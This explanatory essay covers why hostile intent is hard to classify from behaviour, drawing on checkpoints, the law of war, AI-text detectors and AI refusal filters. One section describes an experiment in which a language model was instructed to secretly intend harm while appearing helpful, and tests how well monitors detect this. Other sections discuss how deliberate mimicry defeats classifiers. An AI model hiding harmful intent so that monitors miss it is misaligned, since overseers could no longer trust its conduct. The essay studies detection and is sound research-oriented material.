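# When Hostile Intent Cannot Be Told from Behaviour: Limits on Classifiers, Feigned Surrender, and Decisions Under Doubt

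## What does it mean to say that hostile intent cannot be seen in behaviour?

Hostile intent is an agent's aim to do harm, as distinct from any harmful act already under way. Soldiers, police officers and the companies that run AI systems all have to judge it from what people do and say, usually before anything has happened. Two agents with opposite aims can behave in exactly the same way until one of them attacks, and until then an observer who has only their behaviour to go on cannot tell them apart. The problem matters for the conduct of war, for autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input) and for deciding whom an AI system should help.

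A soldier walks out of a ruined building with both hands raised. The soldier may be surrendering, or may be waiting to throw a grenade once the enemy comes close. Enemy troops across the street can't tell which, because the two look alike from there. If they shoot a soldier who means to surrender, they break the law of war, but trusting one who doesn't could get them killed.

A suicide bomber may drive towards a military checkpoint without slowing down, but so may a driver who means no harm. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, quotes Capt. Michael Harrison, who deployed twice to Afghanistan with the US Army, as saying that the intent of a speeding car was "very difficult to assess". Harrison said the driver might not be able to read the warning signs: "You can't tell." Other people the clinic interviewed recalled drivers who had faulty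 brakes, were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, or had the radio on and never heard the warning shots.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out that a request for an AI system to scan a private codebase for common security holes may be legitimate testing or the first step of a break-in. The wording is the same in either case. They write that the user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone.

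### The terms

A classifier is any rule, human or machine, that assigns a case to a class based on observable features, such as the speed of the car, the position of the hands or the wording of the request. A sentry's training and a spam filter are both classifiers. If nobody can observe the true class directly, that class is a hidden label. For the soldier, the driver and the person at the keyboard, the hidden label is their intent.

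A classifier raises a false alarm when it judges a harmless case hostile, and commits a miss when it judges a hostile case harmless. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, ran into false alarms in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and the staff wanted commercial AI models to help them read the traces. Their requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safety filters blocked them. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, and Fortune (2026) reported that they used it to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Hugging Face added in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not see this as an argument against safety measures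 on hosted models.

The base rate is the share of hostile cases among all cases, and it depends on which cases one counts. A US Army officer told the Harvard researchers that when someone came close enough to trigger the warning procedure, "nine times out of ten" the person just wasn't paying attention. Hostile drivers presumably made up a far smaller share of all drivers on that road. If one car in a thousand carries a bomb, and bombers approach exactly as everyone else does, a sentry who has watched a car approach should still put the chance of a bomb at one in a thousand.

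Statisticians call a hidden property identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. A coin's bias is identifiable from tosses: a slight bias may not show in a few tosses, but enough of them will reveal how large it is. Two numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone, however many times someone is told the sum, because many different pairs add up to the same total.

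Intent can fail in the same way. Two intents are behaviourally indistinguishable, for a given observer over a given period, when they produce the same distribution of observations:

$$P(\text{observations} \mid \text{hostile}) = P(\text{observations} \mid \text{harmless})$$

When this is true, more examples of the same kind, a faster computer or a more experienced sentry will not help. Most real cases involve partial overlap, and its size can be measured. By this standard, Hugging Face's "cannot" is a little strong. The blocked requests show that the filters did not separate a responder from an attacker, but not whether other information the providers held, such as the account's history, could have done so.

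### Act, status and intent

The word "hostile" can describe an act, a status or an intent. An act is something a person does, such as firing a rifle. A status is a person's standing, such as soldier, civilian, prisoner or authorised tester. An intent is what a person means to do but may never do.

US military rules treat hostile acts and hostile intent as separate grounds for using force. *Internet Attacks*, a paper on rules of engagement for information warfare, reprints the standing rules' definition of a hostile act as "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces and certain others. The same rules define hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". A force's status is a further ground. Under the policy in *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, a chapter of a US Navy manual, US troops "need not observe a hostile act or demonstrated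 hostile intent" before engaging a force that the proper authority has declared hostile.

Acts, status and intent call for different evidence. An act is visible once it happens, but by then it may be too late to prevent it. Status can usually be established from evidence other than current behaviour, such as a uniform, a unit's roster or a signed contract. Intent concerns the future, and an agent with a reason to hide it may leave no evidence of it.

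The Navy manual's phrase is "demonstrated" hostile intent. The qualifier replaces a question about a person's mind with one about their conduct, which a soldier can at least try to answer. Judging intent is still difficult, because the conduct matters only as a sign of what the person will do next. It becomes harder when soldiers may respond to a threat earlier, because they have seen less of it. The standing rules define "imminent" as not necessarily immediate or instantaneous, a definition that the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises as dangerously broad.

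In practice the categories overlap. A French commander who served in Afghanistan described a convoy leaving base while a shepherd nearby talked on the phone, "clearly relaying information" on its position. The commander called this a clear hostile act, but then asked whether one could really just kill the man. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study of how four armies used self-defence in Afghanistan, reports that he would not have given the order and believed many other forces would have fired. Observers could see only a man on a phone, and whether that was an act of war depended on what he was saying and why. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse contains a similar mixture, covering dual-use work that a user carries out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Authorisation is a status that paperwork can establish, but no document can prove good intent.

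The law of war draws similar distinctions. The main text here is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it. Under the Protocol, a combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical staff and chaplains, and has the right to take part in the fighting. A civilian is roughly anyone else, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Neither status depends on what the person wants. A conscript who plans to desert tonight is still a combatant, and a farmer who hates the occupying army is still a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends on what they do. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or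 prepare to attack. If the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly.

The Protocol forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or whom wounds or sickness have left incapable of self-defence, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Protection for someone surrendering therefore depends on an expressed intention and on later acts, both of which an enemy can see. Sincerity is addressed only in the separate ban on perfidy, the crime of inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection with intent to betray it. The commentator Michael Cottier, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, explains that the protection covers the time between soldiers giving up and coming into enemy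 hands as prisoners of war. During that time, the enemy has little evidence of their intent beyond their raised hands.

### Three causes of failure

Observers sometimes misjudge a person because they miss the evidence that would have settled the matter, or never put it together. This happened in August 2009, when Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that "Every input I had pointed in the same direction", but that a system that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Better sensors, training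 and software help with this kind of poor perception.

They help much less where honest and hostile people happen to act alike. Farmers in Afghanistan dug irrigation ditches, insurgents dug holes for roadside bombs, and Gaston records that soldiers shot civilians who were digging ditches because they presumed the civilians were burying explosives. People ran from their houses during night raids because armed strangers had broken in, and soldiers took the running for a tactical manoeuvre. In Helmand, US soldiers on patrol saw a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can and shot him on sight. People there use these cans for water and petrol, and bomb-makers use them too. The man was unarmed and carried nothing for making bombs. There is no sign that the soldiers misperceived what they saw. This is natural overlap, a resemblance that nobody arranged, and a clearer view of the same scene would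 not have removed it.

In mimicry, by contrast, the hostile side deliberately creates the resemblance. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), an analysis of what a combatant can justifiably believe about a target, considers a soldier who mistakes a fighter for a civilian. A later inquiry might fault the soldier's perception, but it might also find that the fighter had gone without a uniform, hidden the weapons, travelled with a child or fed false data to intelligence networks. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* discusses deception aimed at an enemy algorithm trained to recognise protected status.

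Mimicry in this sense has to be deliberate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. The scale runs from the stick insect, which fools predators with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so, to the poker player, who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes and would play differently against someone else. The difference matters in practice for a classifier because a bomber who learns which signs an army treats as suspicious can avoid them, whereas farmers do not change how they dig when the army updates its list.

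A single incident can mix all of these. A US Army handbook cited by the Harvard researchers describes Afghanistan as a place where the enemy and the civilian population "dress alike and often act alike". That likeness was partly coincidence and partly deliberate cover, and a soldier deciding how to act would rarely have known how much of it was deliberate.

### Who is watching, for how long, and by what means

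The jerry can also shows why it is too simple to say that nobody could have known. From the riverbank, a closed can of water looks the same as a closed can of explosives. A search would have told them apart in seconds, though at some risk to the searcher. Two cases are indistinguishable only to a particular observer, over a particular period and with a particular means of access, so changing any one of these may make it possible to tell them apart.

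An experiment on language models varies all three. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a model a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because the situation offered no opportunity. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change, and Amram removed any answer that revealed the secret. The task was to distinguish the remaining answers from those the same model gave without the hidden instruction.

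Amram scored each observer by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that read the answers and judged which instruction lay behind them, scored 0.48. The model that had written the answers scored 0.36 at the same task. Amram then tested a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Amram measured the probability this model assigned to each answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description, without prompting it for a verdict. The difference between the two, summed over 30 answers, gave an AUC of 0.94.

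Seeing more output also made hidden traits easier to detect. In a parallel test, the hidden trait was a love of owls or of trains, and the models produced only strings of numbers. The base model scored 0.62 on one string and 0.96 on thirty. But when the hidden trait was a wish to harm or a wish for friendship, the base model scored 0.52 on thirty strings, and the prompted classifiers could not tell the two intentions apart either. The base model had scored 0.88 on the same two intentions in ordinary prose.

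Amram knew the right answers because the "intent" in this experiment was a sentence in a prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that a model instructed to play a deceiver has any deceptive intent of its own. It may only be following directions in a fiction. Labelling a case as deception requires claims about the system's beliefs and goals, and they argue that for current language models the facts may not settle those claims even in principle. If so, there may be no correct label to find.

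A person usually does have a hostile or innocent intent, and organisations look for better ways to learn which it is. Soldiers at a checkpoint warn a driver by shouting, shining a laser and showing their weapons, then watch how the driver responds. An Army lawyer told the Harvard researchers that troops take a driver who keeps speeding to have seen the warning shot, to know the rules and to be breaking them on purpose. None of this follows if the driver never heard the shot. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a programme that opens its strongest models to security professionals, asks for identification and details of the applicant's work. These provide information that the wording of a request cannot contain, though OpenAI does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

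### The same limit for people and machines

If hostile and harmless agents produce the same observations, any rule based on those observations will treat them alike, whether a computer or a sergeant applies it. Intuition and long experience also depend on evidence, so they cannot detect a difference that the observer has no evidence of.

Ramos would disagree. A child crouched by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, while a machine compares pixels with learned patterns: "AI computes; it does not judge." This is partly right, since a soldier who has patrolled the same street for months knows which children play there and when, while a newly installed camera has no record of this. But that advantage comes from having observed more, and a drone may have recorded the street all night while the soldier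 slept. People may also make better use of the cues they get, but that is a testable claim about the machine's poor perception. If a playing child and a child with a bomb give the same cues, neither a soldier nor a machine can tell them apart.

Ramos's case for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions could still hold on other grounds, such as who is accountable for a mistake. After the platoon fired on the wrong location in 2009, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

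## How much can any classifier learn when hostile and harmless behaviour overlap?

When hostile and harmless people behave differently on average but not every time, a classifier can learn something about intent from behaviour. The more their behaviour overlaps, the less it can learn. A checkpoint example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Soldiers signal to each approaching driver and see only whether the driver stops, slows down or keeps going.

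| What the driver does | Harmless drivers | Hostile drivers | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slows down | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Keeps going | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, which is the overlap between the two groups. Subtracting this from 1 gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Hostile drivers keep going 30% of the time and harmless drivers 10%, a gap of 0.2, and no other event at this checkpoint has a larger one.

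### The least error any rule can make

However complicated a classifier is inside, its verdicts amount to a list of observations that it calls hostile. Call the list *A*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a harmless driver does something on the list, and the miss rate is the probability that a hostile driver does something that isn't on it. Adding them gives

$$\text{false alarms} + \text{misses} = 1 - \big[P(A \mid \text{hostile}) - P(A \mid \text{harmless})\big] \;\geq\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

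The inequality holds because the bracket is the difference between two probabilities of the same event, and TV is the largest such difference. Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) also prove that a classifier always reaches the minimum by flagging whatever is more probable under the hostile source than under the harmless one.

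At the checkpoint, the minimum sum of the two error rates is 0.8. A sentry who flags as hostile only the drivers who keep going raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless drivers and misses 70% of hostile ones. If the sentry also flags the drivers who slow down, the rates become 30% and 50%, which still add up to 0.8. Flagging everybody, flagging nobody and tossing a coin each give a sum of 1. Observing the cars' behaviour can therefore lower the sum from 1 to 0.8 at best.

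Useful error rates require a much larger TV distance. The form of the inequality in *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) implies that TV must be at least 1 − 2δ for both rates to be at most δ. A commander who wants each error rate to be at most 5% therefore needs a distance of at least 0.9.

### Ranking drivers by suspicion

Many classifiers give a score instead of a verdict and leave the user to choose the score at which to act. The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in Amram's experiment, with tied pairs counted as half. It equals the area under a curve that plots the share of hostile cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Le Cam's lemma puts a ceiling over that curve, because the share caught can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated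 Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out the area under the ceiling:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

"Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" derives the bound to argue that AI-written text becomes harder to detect as models write more like people, but the bound holds for any two distributions. For the checkpoint, it limits AUROC to at most 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 would need a total variation distance of at least about 0.55.

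At the checkpoint, the best possible AUROC is 0.62, below the bound of 0.68. The best ranking puts drivers who keep going first, then those who slow down, then those who stop. In a random pair of one hostile and one harmless driver, the hostile driver ranks higher 41% of the time and ties 42% of the time, which gives 0.62 when ties count as half. The bound can be reached only with a particular kind of overlap. Suppose a fifth of hostile drivers did something no harmless driver does, a fifth of harmless drivers did something no hostile driver does, and everyone else behaved alike. The distance would still be 0.2, but the best possible AUROC would be 0.68.

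Chakraborty and colleagues say the best detector's AUROC equals the bound, which is not true in general. The best AUROC for a given distance can be as low as 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.60 here. The error doesn't affect their main conclusion, since both ends of the range approach 1 as the distance approaches 1, but some of their estimates of what an ideal detector could achieve are too high.

### What training and sensors can change

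The derivation makes no assumption about how the classifier arrived at its list. Schnell (2026) states the consequence in *Who Wrote This?*, a paper on detectors of AI-written essays: "No algorithm can beat the error imposed by the statistical experiment itself."

More training data can still help a bad classifier. A new sentry may believe that hostile drivers always speed up, and watching thousands of cars and being told afterwards which were hostile would correct that. But even unlimited data of this kind can teach the sentry no more than the table above, and the minimum of 0.8 already assumes that the sentry knows the table exactly.

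Processing the data can't increase the distance between the two groups either, but it can reduce it. If a camera system logs only whether each car slowed down, and harmless and hostile drivers both slow down 20% of the time, the two groups are identical in the log and the distance falls from 0.2 to zero. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) notes that passing two distributions through the same map cannot increase the total variation distance between them. This is because every set of outputs corresponds to some set of inputs, and the original distance already accounts for the gap in probability on that set.

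A new sensor is different because it adds to the observation. Suppose soldiers bury a scale in the road, and it registers a heavy load under 60% of hostile cars and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the driver does at the signal. There are now six possible observations instead of three. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each gives an overlap of 0.47, so the distance rises to 0.53 and the two error rates could sum to as little as 0.47. A sensor that recorded the car's colour would presumably change nothing. Schnell points out that extra evidence can't make the best possible classifier worse, but isn't guaranteed to improve it.

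The argument so far assumes a single fixed table, but in practice there isn't one. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language don't draw their sentences from the same distribution, so a detector has to work for a whole family of human writers. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. Another group built detectors for a single standardised exam and reported almost perfect separation, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

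The same could happen to the sentry. On a road where the warning sign has faded, harmless drivers might stop, slow down or keep going with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same as for hostile drivers, so the distance between the two distributions would be zero. A rule the army had tested on the first road would still flag drivers who keep going, but its false alarm rate among harmless drivers would rise from 10% to 30%.

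### What the base rate does to a warning sign

False-alarm and miss rates don't depend on how many hostile drivers there are, but the meaning of an alarm does. Say that 1 driver in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 drivers, 100 are hostile and 30 of those keep going. Of the 99,900 harmless drivers, 9,990 keep going. So a driver who ignores the signal is hostile with probability

$$\frac{30}{30 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.3\%$$

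Ignoring the signal triples the odds that a driver is hostile, but those odds started at 1 to 999, so among drivers who keep going there are still 333 harmless ones for every hostile one. If the car also registers as heavy on the buried scale, the probability that its driver is hostile rises to about 1.8%.

Schnell gives a similar calculation for a much better detector, which catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written. If only 1% are, the chance falls to about 16% with the same detector.

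A low base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. At this checkpoint, the most accurate rule based on the same observations is to classify every driver as harmless. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it never detects a hostile driver. Anyone who hears that a system for detecting hostile intent is 99.9% accurate should ask how it compares with that rule.

### Watching the same driver fifty times

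Chakraborty and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, whose bound seems to make detection hopeless when the distance is small. They replied that an observer often has more than one observation. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account belongs to a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, any two distributions that differ at all can be told apart given enough posts, because the distance between whole collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

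The argument takes two steps. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most the sum of those square roots. For one observation at the checkpoint, that sum is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.965$$

For independent observations the probabilities multiply, and so do the sums. After *n* observations the overlap, and with it the smallest possible sum of the two errors, is at most $0.965^n$. After 50 observations the overlap is therefore at most about 0.17, compared with 0.8 after one. By a rough calculation, the true figure is nearer 0.06. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) multiplies the sums in the same way to prove that a successful test exists once there are enough samples.

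*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) explains that total variation distance alone doesn't determine how many observations an observer needs. At the same distance, rare but conclusive signs are more useful over time than common but ambiguous ones. The imaginary drivers of whom a fifth on each side do something that gives them away have a distance of 0.2, as do the drivers in the table. But each observation shrinks their overlap to 0.8 of its previous size, so the two error rates can sum to 0.17 after only eight observations. For the drivers in the table, the inequalities that Avital and colleagues use show that the sum after eight observations is still at least 0.34.

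Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Schnell considers the two sets of results compatible, because one describes what happens when the distributions move closer together, and the other describes how much a classifier can learn from the remaining difference when it has more evidence.

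How much this helps with hostile intent depends on whether the conditions hold. If the distributions are identical, the sum of square roots is exactly 1 and stays 1 when raised to the power of 50. Amram's strings of numbers may be close to this case, since thirty of them revealed a love of owls or trains but not a wish to harm.

Independence is a hard condition to meet. If every response were independent, a driver would have to fail to stop after seven warnings in a row before hostile became more likely than harmless at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Soldiers at a checkpoint might give several warnings within a few seconds. But a driver with worn brakes, or with the radio on, will fail to respond to the seventh warning for the same reason as the first, so the seven failures give little more evidence than one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent text, which requires more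 samples as the dependence grows. Their extension still assumes that the text falls into groups that are independent of each other, such as paragraphs on different topics. If every observation simply repeats the first, the distance is still 0.2 after fifty observations.

Some attackers also act only once. A commuter may cross the same checkpoint fifty times in two months, but a suicide bomber carries a bomb across it once. The bomber's earlier crossings may predate any plan or deliberately imitate an ordinary commute. AI providers and social media companies are better placed, because an account can leave a long history before anyone uses it to do damage.

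Fifty independent observations would allow a rule with roughly 3% false alarms and 3% misses, but most of the people it flagged would still be harmless because hostile drivers are rare. Among 100,000 drivers, 100 of them hostile, the rule would catch about 97 of the hostile ones and flag around 3,000 harmless people. A stricter rule would flag fewer harmless people but miss more attackers.

### Records that leave out intent

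So far we have assumed that the sentry knows the table. In practice someone has to estimate it, most obviously by counting past cases in which the driver's intent is known. Few such cases have been recorded, and the gaps in the records aren't random.

The same difficulty arises in courts and banks. Judges who decide on bail want to know whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that nobody finds out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working on software for approving small loans. The records showed whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the people loan officers had turned down would have done so. When past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see, researchers call it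 the selective labels problem, a term D'Amour traces to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

Suppose soldiers at the checkpoint turn back every driver who ignores the signal and let the others through. To make the analyst's task easier, suppose also that every hostile driver who gets through then attacks, so that the intent of everyone who passes eventually becomes known. Of 100,000 drivers, 70 pass and attack. Another 10,020 ignore the signal and are turned back, and nobody learns their intent. An analyst with these records can conclude only that between 70 and 10,090 of the drivers were hostile, when the true number is 100. The records contain no information about how dangerous the drivers who ignore the signal are, which is what the soldiers most need to know.

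Real records are patchier than this. If soldiers fire on a car, they may find a bomb in the wreck, which shows that the attack was real. If they find none, the driver was probably harmless, but investigators may never learn why the car didn't stop. If a driver turns round and leaves, there is no car to search. A driver who passes peacefully may have been harmless or may have been scouting.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selective records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two assumptions. Roughly, the recorded features must account for why some outcomes are missing, and every kind of case must have had some chance of yielding an outcome. Soldiers probably violate the first assumption whenever they react to a face or a tone of voice that no one records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms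 under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges, too, likely rely on private information, and warns that ignoring this information gives inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Meeting the second assumption would require soldiers to wave through a random sample of the cars that ignored their signal, and it's hard to imagine an army agreeing to that.

Without these assumptions, an analyst can often compute only a range. D'Amour shows that, for a program that has never made live decisions, the range widens with the share of cases that people refused but the program would have accepted. Those are the cases in which the program might improve on people's decisions.

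De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose another way to fill the gap, which is to replace the missing outcomes with experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently decide the same way. This seems reasonable for doctors whose patients' outcomes later confirm most of their judgements. It looks risky for hostile intent, because a program that learned from the soldiers who mistook Afghan ditch-diggers for bombers would learn their mistake.

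### Finding hidden groups from several signs

Epidemiologists often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. They assume that people belong to hidden groups, such as sick and healthy, and use latent-class models to find the groups that best explain the combined results of several imperfect tests. The same method could in principle identify hostile drivers even if nobody had confirmed any driver's intent.

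One sign isn't enough to tell whether any drivers are hostile. At the checkpoint, an observer who doesn't know who is hostile sees only that 69.98% of drivers stop, 20% slow down and 10.02% keep going. These figures fit a population in which 1 driver in 1,000 is hostile, but they fit equally well a population of harmless drivers who happen to behave in those proportions.

Three yes-or-no signs can be enough to estimate the share of hostile drivers and how often each sign appears in each of the two groups. Those are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the signs' eight combinations supply seven independent numbers. Two signs supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Matching counts don't prove that the equations have a single solution, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three-sign models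 are identifiable for almost all values of the unknowns. The exceptions include the case where the signs are equally common in both groups, so the method can't distinguish hostile drivers from harmless ones when both behave the same way.

The theorem requires the signs to be independent within each group. Among harmless drivers, for example, one sign must not help predict another. Medical tests often violate this requirement, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, because two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or because severe disease makes every test more likely to detect it. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of accuracy, but did much less damage than treating one imperfect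 test as perfect.

At a checkpoint, fear could play the part that severity plays in disease. A frightened but harmless driver may brake late, sweat and give confused answers. A model that treats these as three separate signs will pick out the frightened drivers as a group, because the signs occur together in them. The theorem also identifies groups without labelling them. It can show that the traffic contains two kinds of driver, but we need outside knowledge to tell which kind is hostile, or whether the difference has anything to do with intent. With 1 hostile driver in 1,000, the model would probably separate locals from strangers, or people in a hurry from people with time, much more easily than hostile drivers from harmless ones.

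### A few known attackers and everyone else

An army knows the intent of some people because they attacked. Everyone else is a mixture of harmless people and hostile people who haven't acted or haven't been caught. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, where the positive data are confirmed members of the class of interest. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that a case may be unlabelled either because it is negative or because it is positive and nobody noticed.

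Suppose 20 out of 100,000 drivers are found to be attackers. There may have been 100 hostile drivers of whom a fifth revealed themselves, or 20 who all did, or 2,000 of whom 1% did. The data can only be used to estimate the product of the share of drivers who are hostile and the share of hostile drivers who reveal themselves. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show that the same problem arises for individuals. If the chance of being positive and the chance of being found out can each depend on a person's features in any way, a model can swap the two and fit the data equally well.

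The most common solution is to assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Bekker and Davis note that under this assumption, a classifier trained only to separate labelled from unlabelled cases will rank everyone in the right order, even if it treats every unlabelled case as negative. At the checkpoint, it would correctly place drivers who keep going at the top, with the AUROC of 0.62 that the overlap allows.

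However, known attackers are probably not a random sample of all attackers. Soldiers are more likely to identify someone clumsy or conspicuous than a hostile driver who behaves like everyone else. Bekker and Davis describe a version of this problem in which positive cases are less likely to be labelled the more they resemble negative ones. For example, diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. A classifier trained as if this sample were random would be best at recognising the kinds of attackers soldiers already catch.

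Even a perfect sample of attackers wouldn't reveal how many there are. Suppose the army knew exactly how hostile drivers behave (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and exactly how the overall traffic behaves. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows why the share of positives, here hostile drivers, can still be undetermined. If part of the negative group behaves just like the positive group, an analyst can count that part as either positive or negative without changing the overall pattern of behaviour. This is true of the harmless drivers at the checkpoint, whose behaviour matches a mixture in which a third behave exactly like hostile drivers and the other two-thirds stop 80% of the time, slow down 20% of the time and never keep going. The traffic data are therefore consistent with any hostile share from zero to about 33%.

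To rule this out, researchers assume irreducibility, which means that the negative group contains no such portion. The easiest way to satisfy this assumption is to find a behaviour that only hostile people show. But *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that the assumption fails when every observation could have come from either class. This is the case at the checkpoint, where one in ten harmless drivers shows even the most suspicious behaviour.

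Observing people for longer might also help. Some medical models use the time until diagnosis to separate people who will never develop a condition from those who haven't developed it yet. Weng and Engelhard explain that this works reliably only if researchers follow patients until new diagnoses stop, when everyone still undiagnosed is truly negative. They note that autism studies rarely last that long, because doctors can diagnose autism well into adulthood. Hostile intent may have no such endpoint. A person can want to attack for years but never do it, for lack of a chance or a weapon, and their record will look the same as if they had never wanted to.

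## What happens when the hostile deliberately imitate the harmless?

Soldiers at the imaginary checkpoint flag drivers who keep going, because 30% of hostile drivers do so and only 10% of harmless ones. Those figures apply when attackers don't know or care what the soldiers look for. Suppose the attackers find out and all stop at the signal. The rule still flags 10% of harmless drivers, but it now misses every attacker. The two error rates add up to 1.1, which is worse than the 1.0 the soldiers would get by tossing a coin.

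If the soldiers notice that every attacker now stops, they can adapt. Of the harmless drivers, 70% stop, 20% slow down and 10% keep going, so stopping has become a weak sign of hostility, and slowing down or driving on proves innocence. The total variation distance between the two groups is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, up from 0.2 before the attackers changed their behaviour. But the attackers can respond by stopping, slowing down and driving on in the same proportions as harmless drivers, which reduces the distance to zero. The minimum error of 0.8 applied only because the attackers' behaviour was fixed, whereas under mimicry they choose it and benefit from confusing the soldiers.

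### When a signal can be believed

Game theorists call this a signalling game. A sender knows something about itself, such as whether it is hostile, and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and decides how to respond. The game is in equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a pooling equilibrium, hostile and harmless senders send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium, they send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a mixed equilibrium, some hostile senders copy the harmless ones, so the signal is only partly informative.

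In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) considers a state that threatens a rival. A tough state would fight if the rival resisted, and a weak one would back down. Either would gain 10 if it made a threat and the rival gave in, and 0 if it made no threat. A tough state would like to prove that it is tough, but it can't do so with words alone, because a weak state can say the same things.

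Suppose a rival's concession is worth 10 to a challenger, and mobilising troops costs a tough state 5 and a weak state 11. A weak state would lose 1 by mobilising even if the rival gave in at once, so it never mobilises, and the rival can treat mobilisation as proof of toughness. If the weak state's cost falls to 7, a successful bluff gains it 3, and mobilisation no longer proves toughness, even though it still costs a weak state more than a tough one. When the rival already believes that the challenger is more than 80% likely to be tough, all challengers mobilise and the rival gives in. Below 80%, weak states bluff just often enough that 80% of the states that mobilise are tough, and the rival resists 15% of the time.

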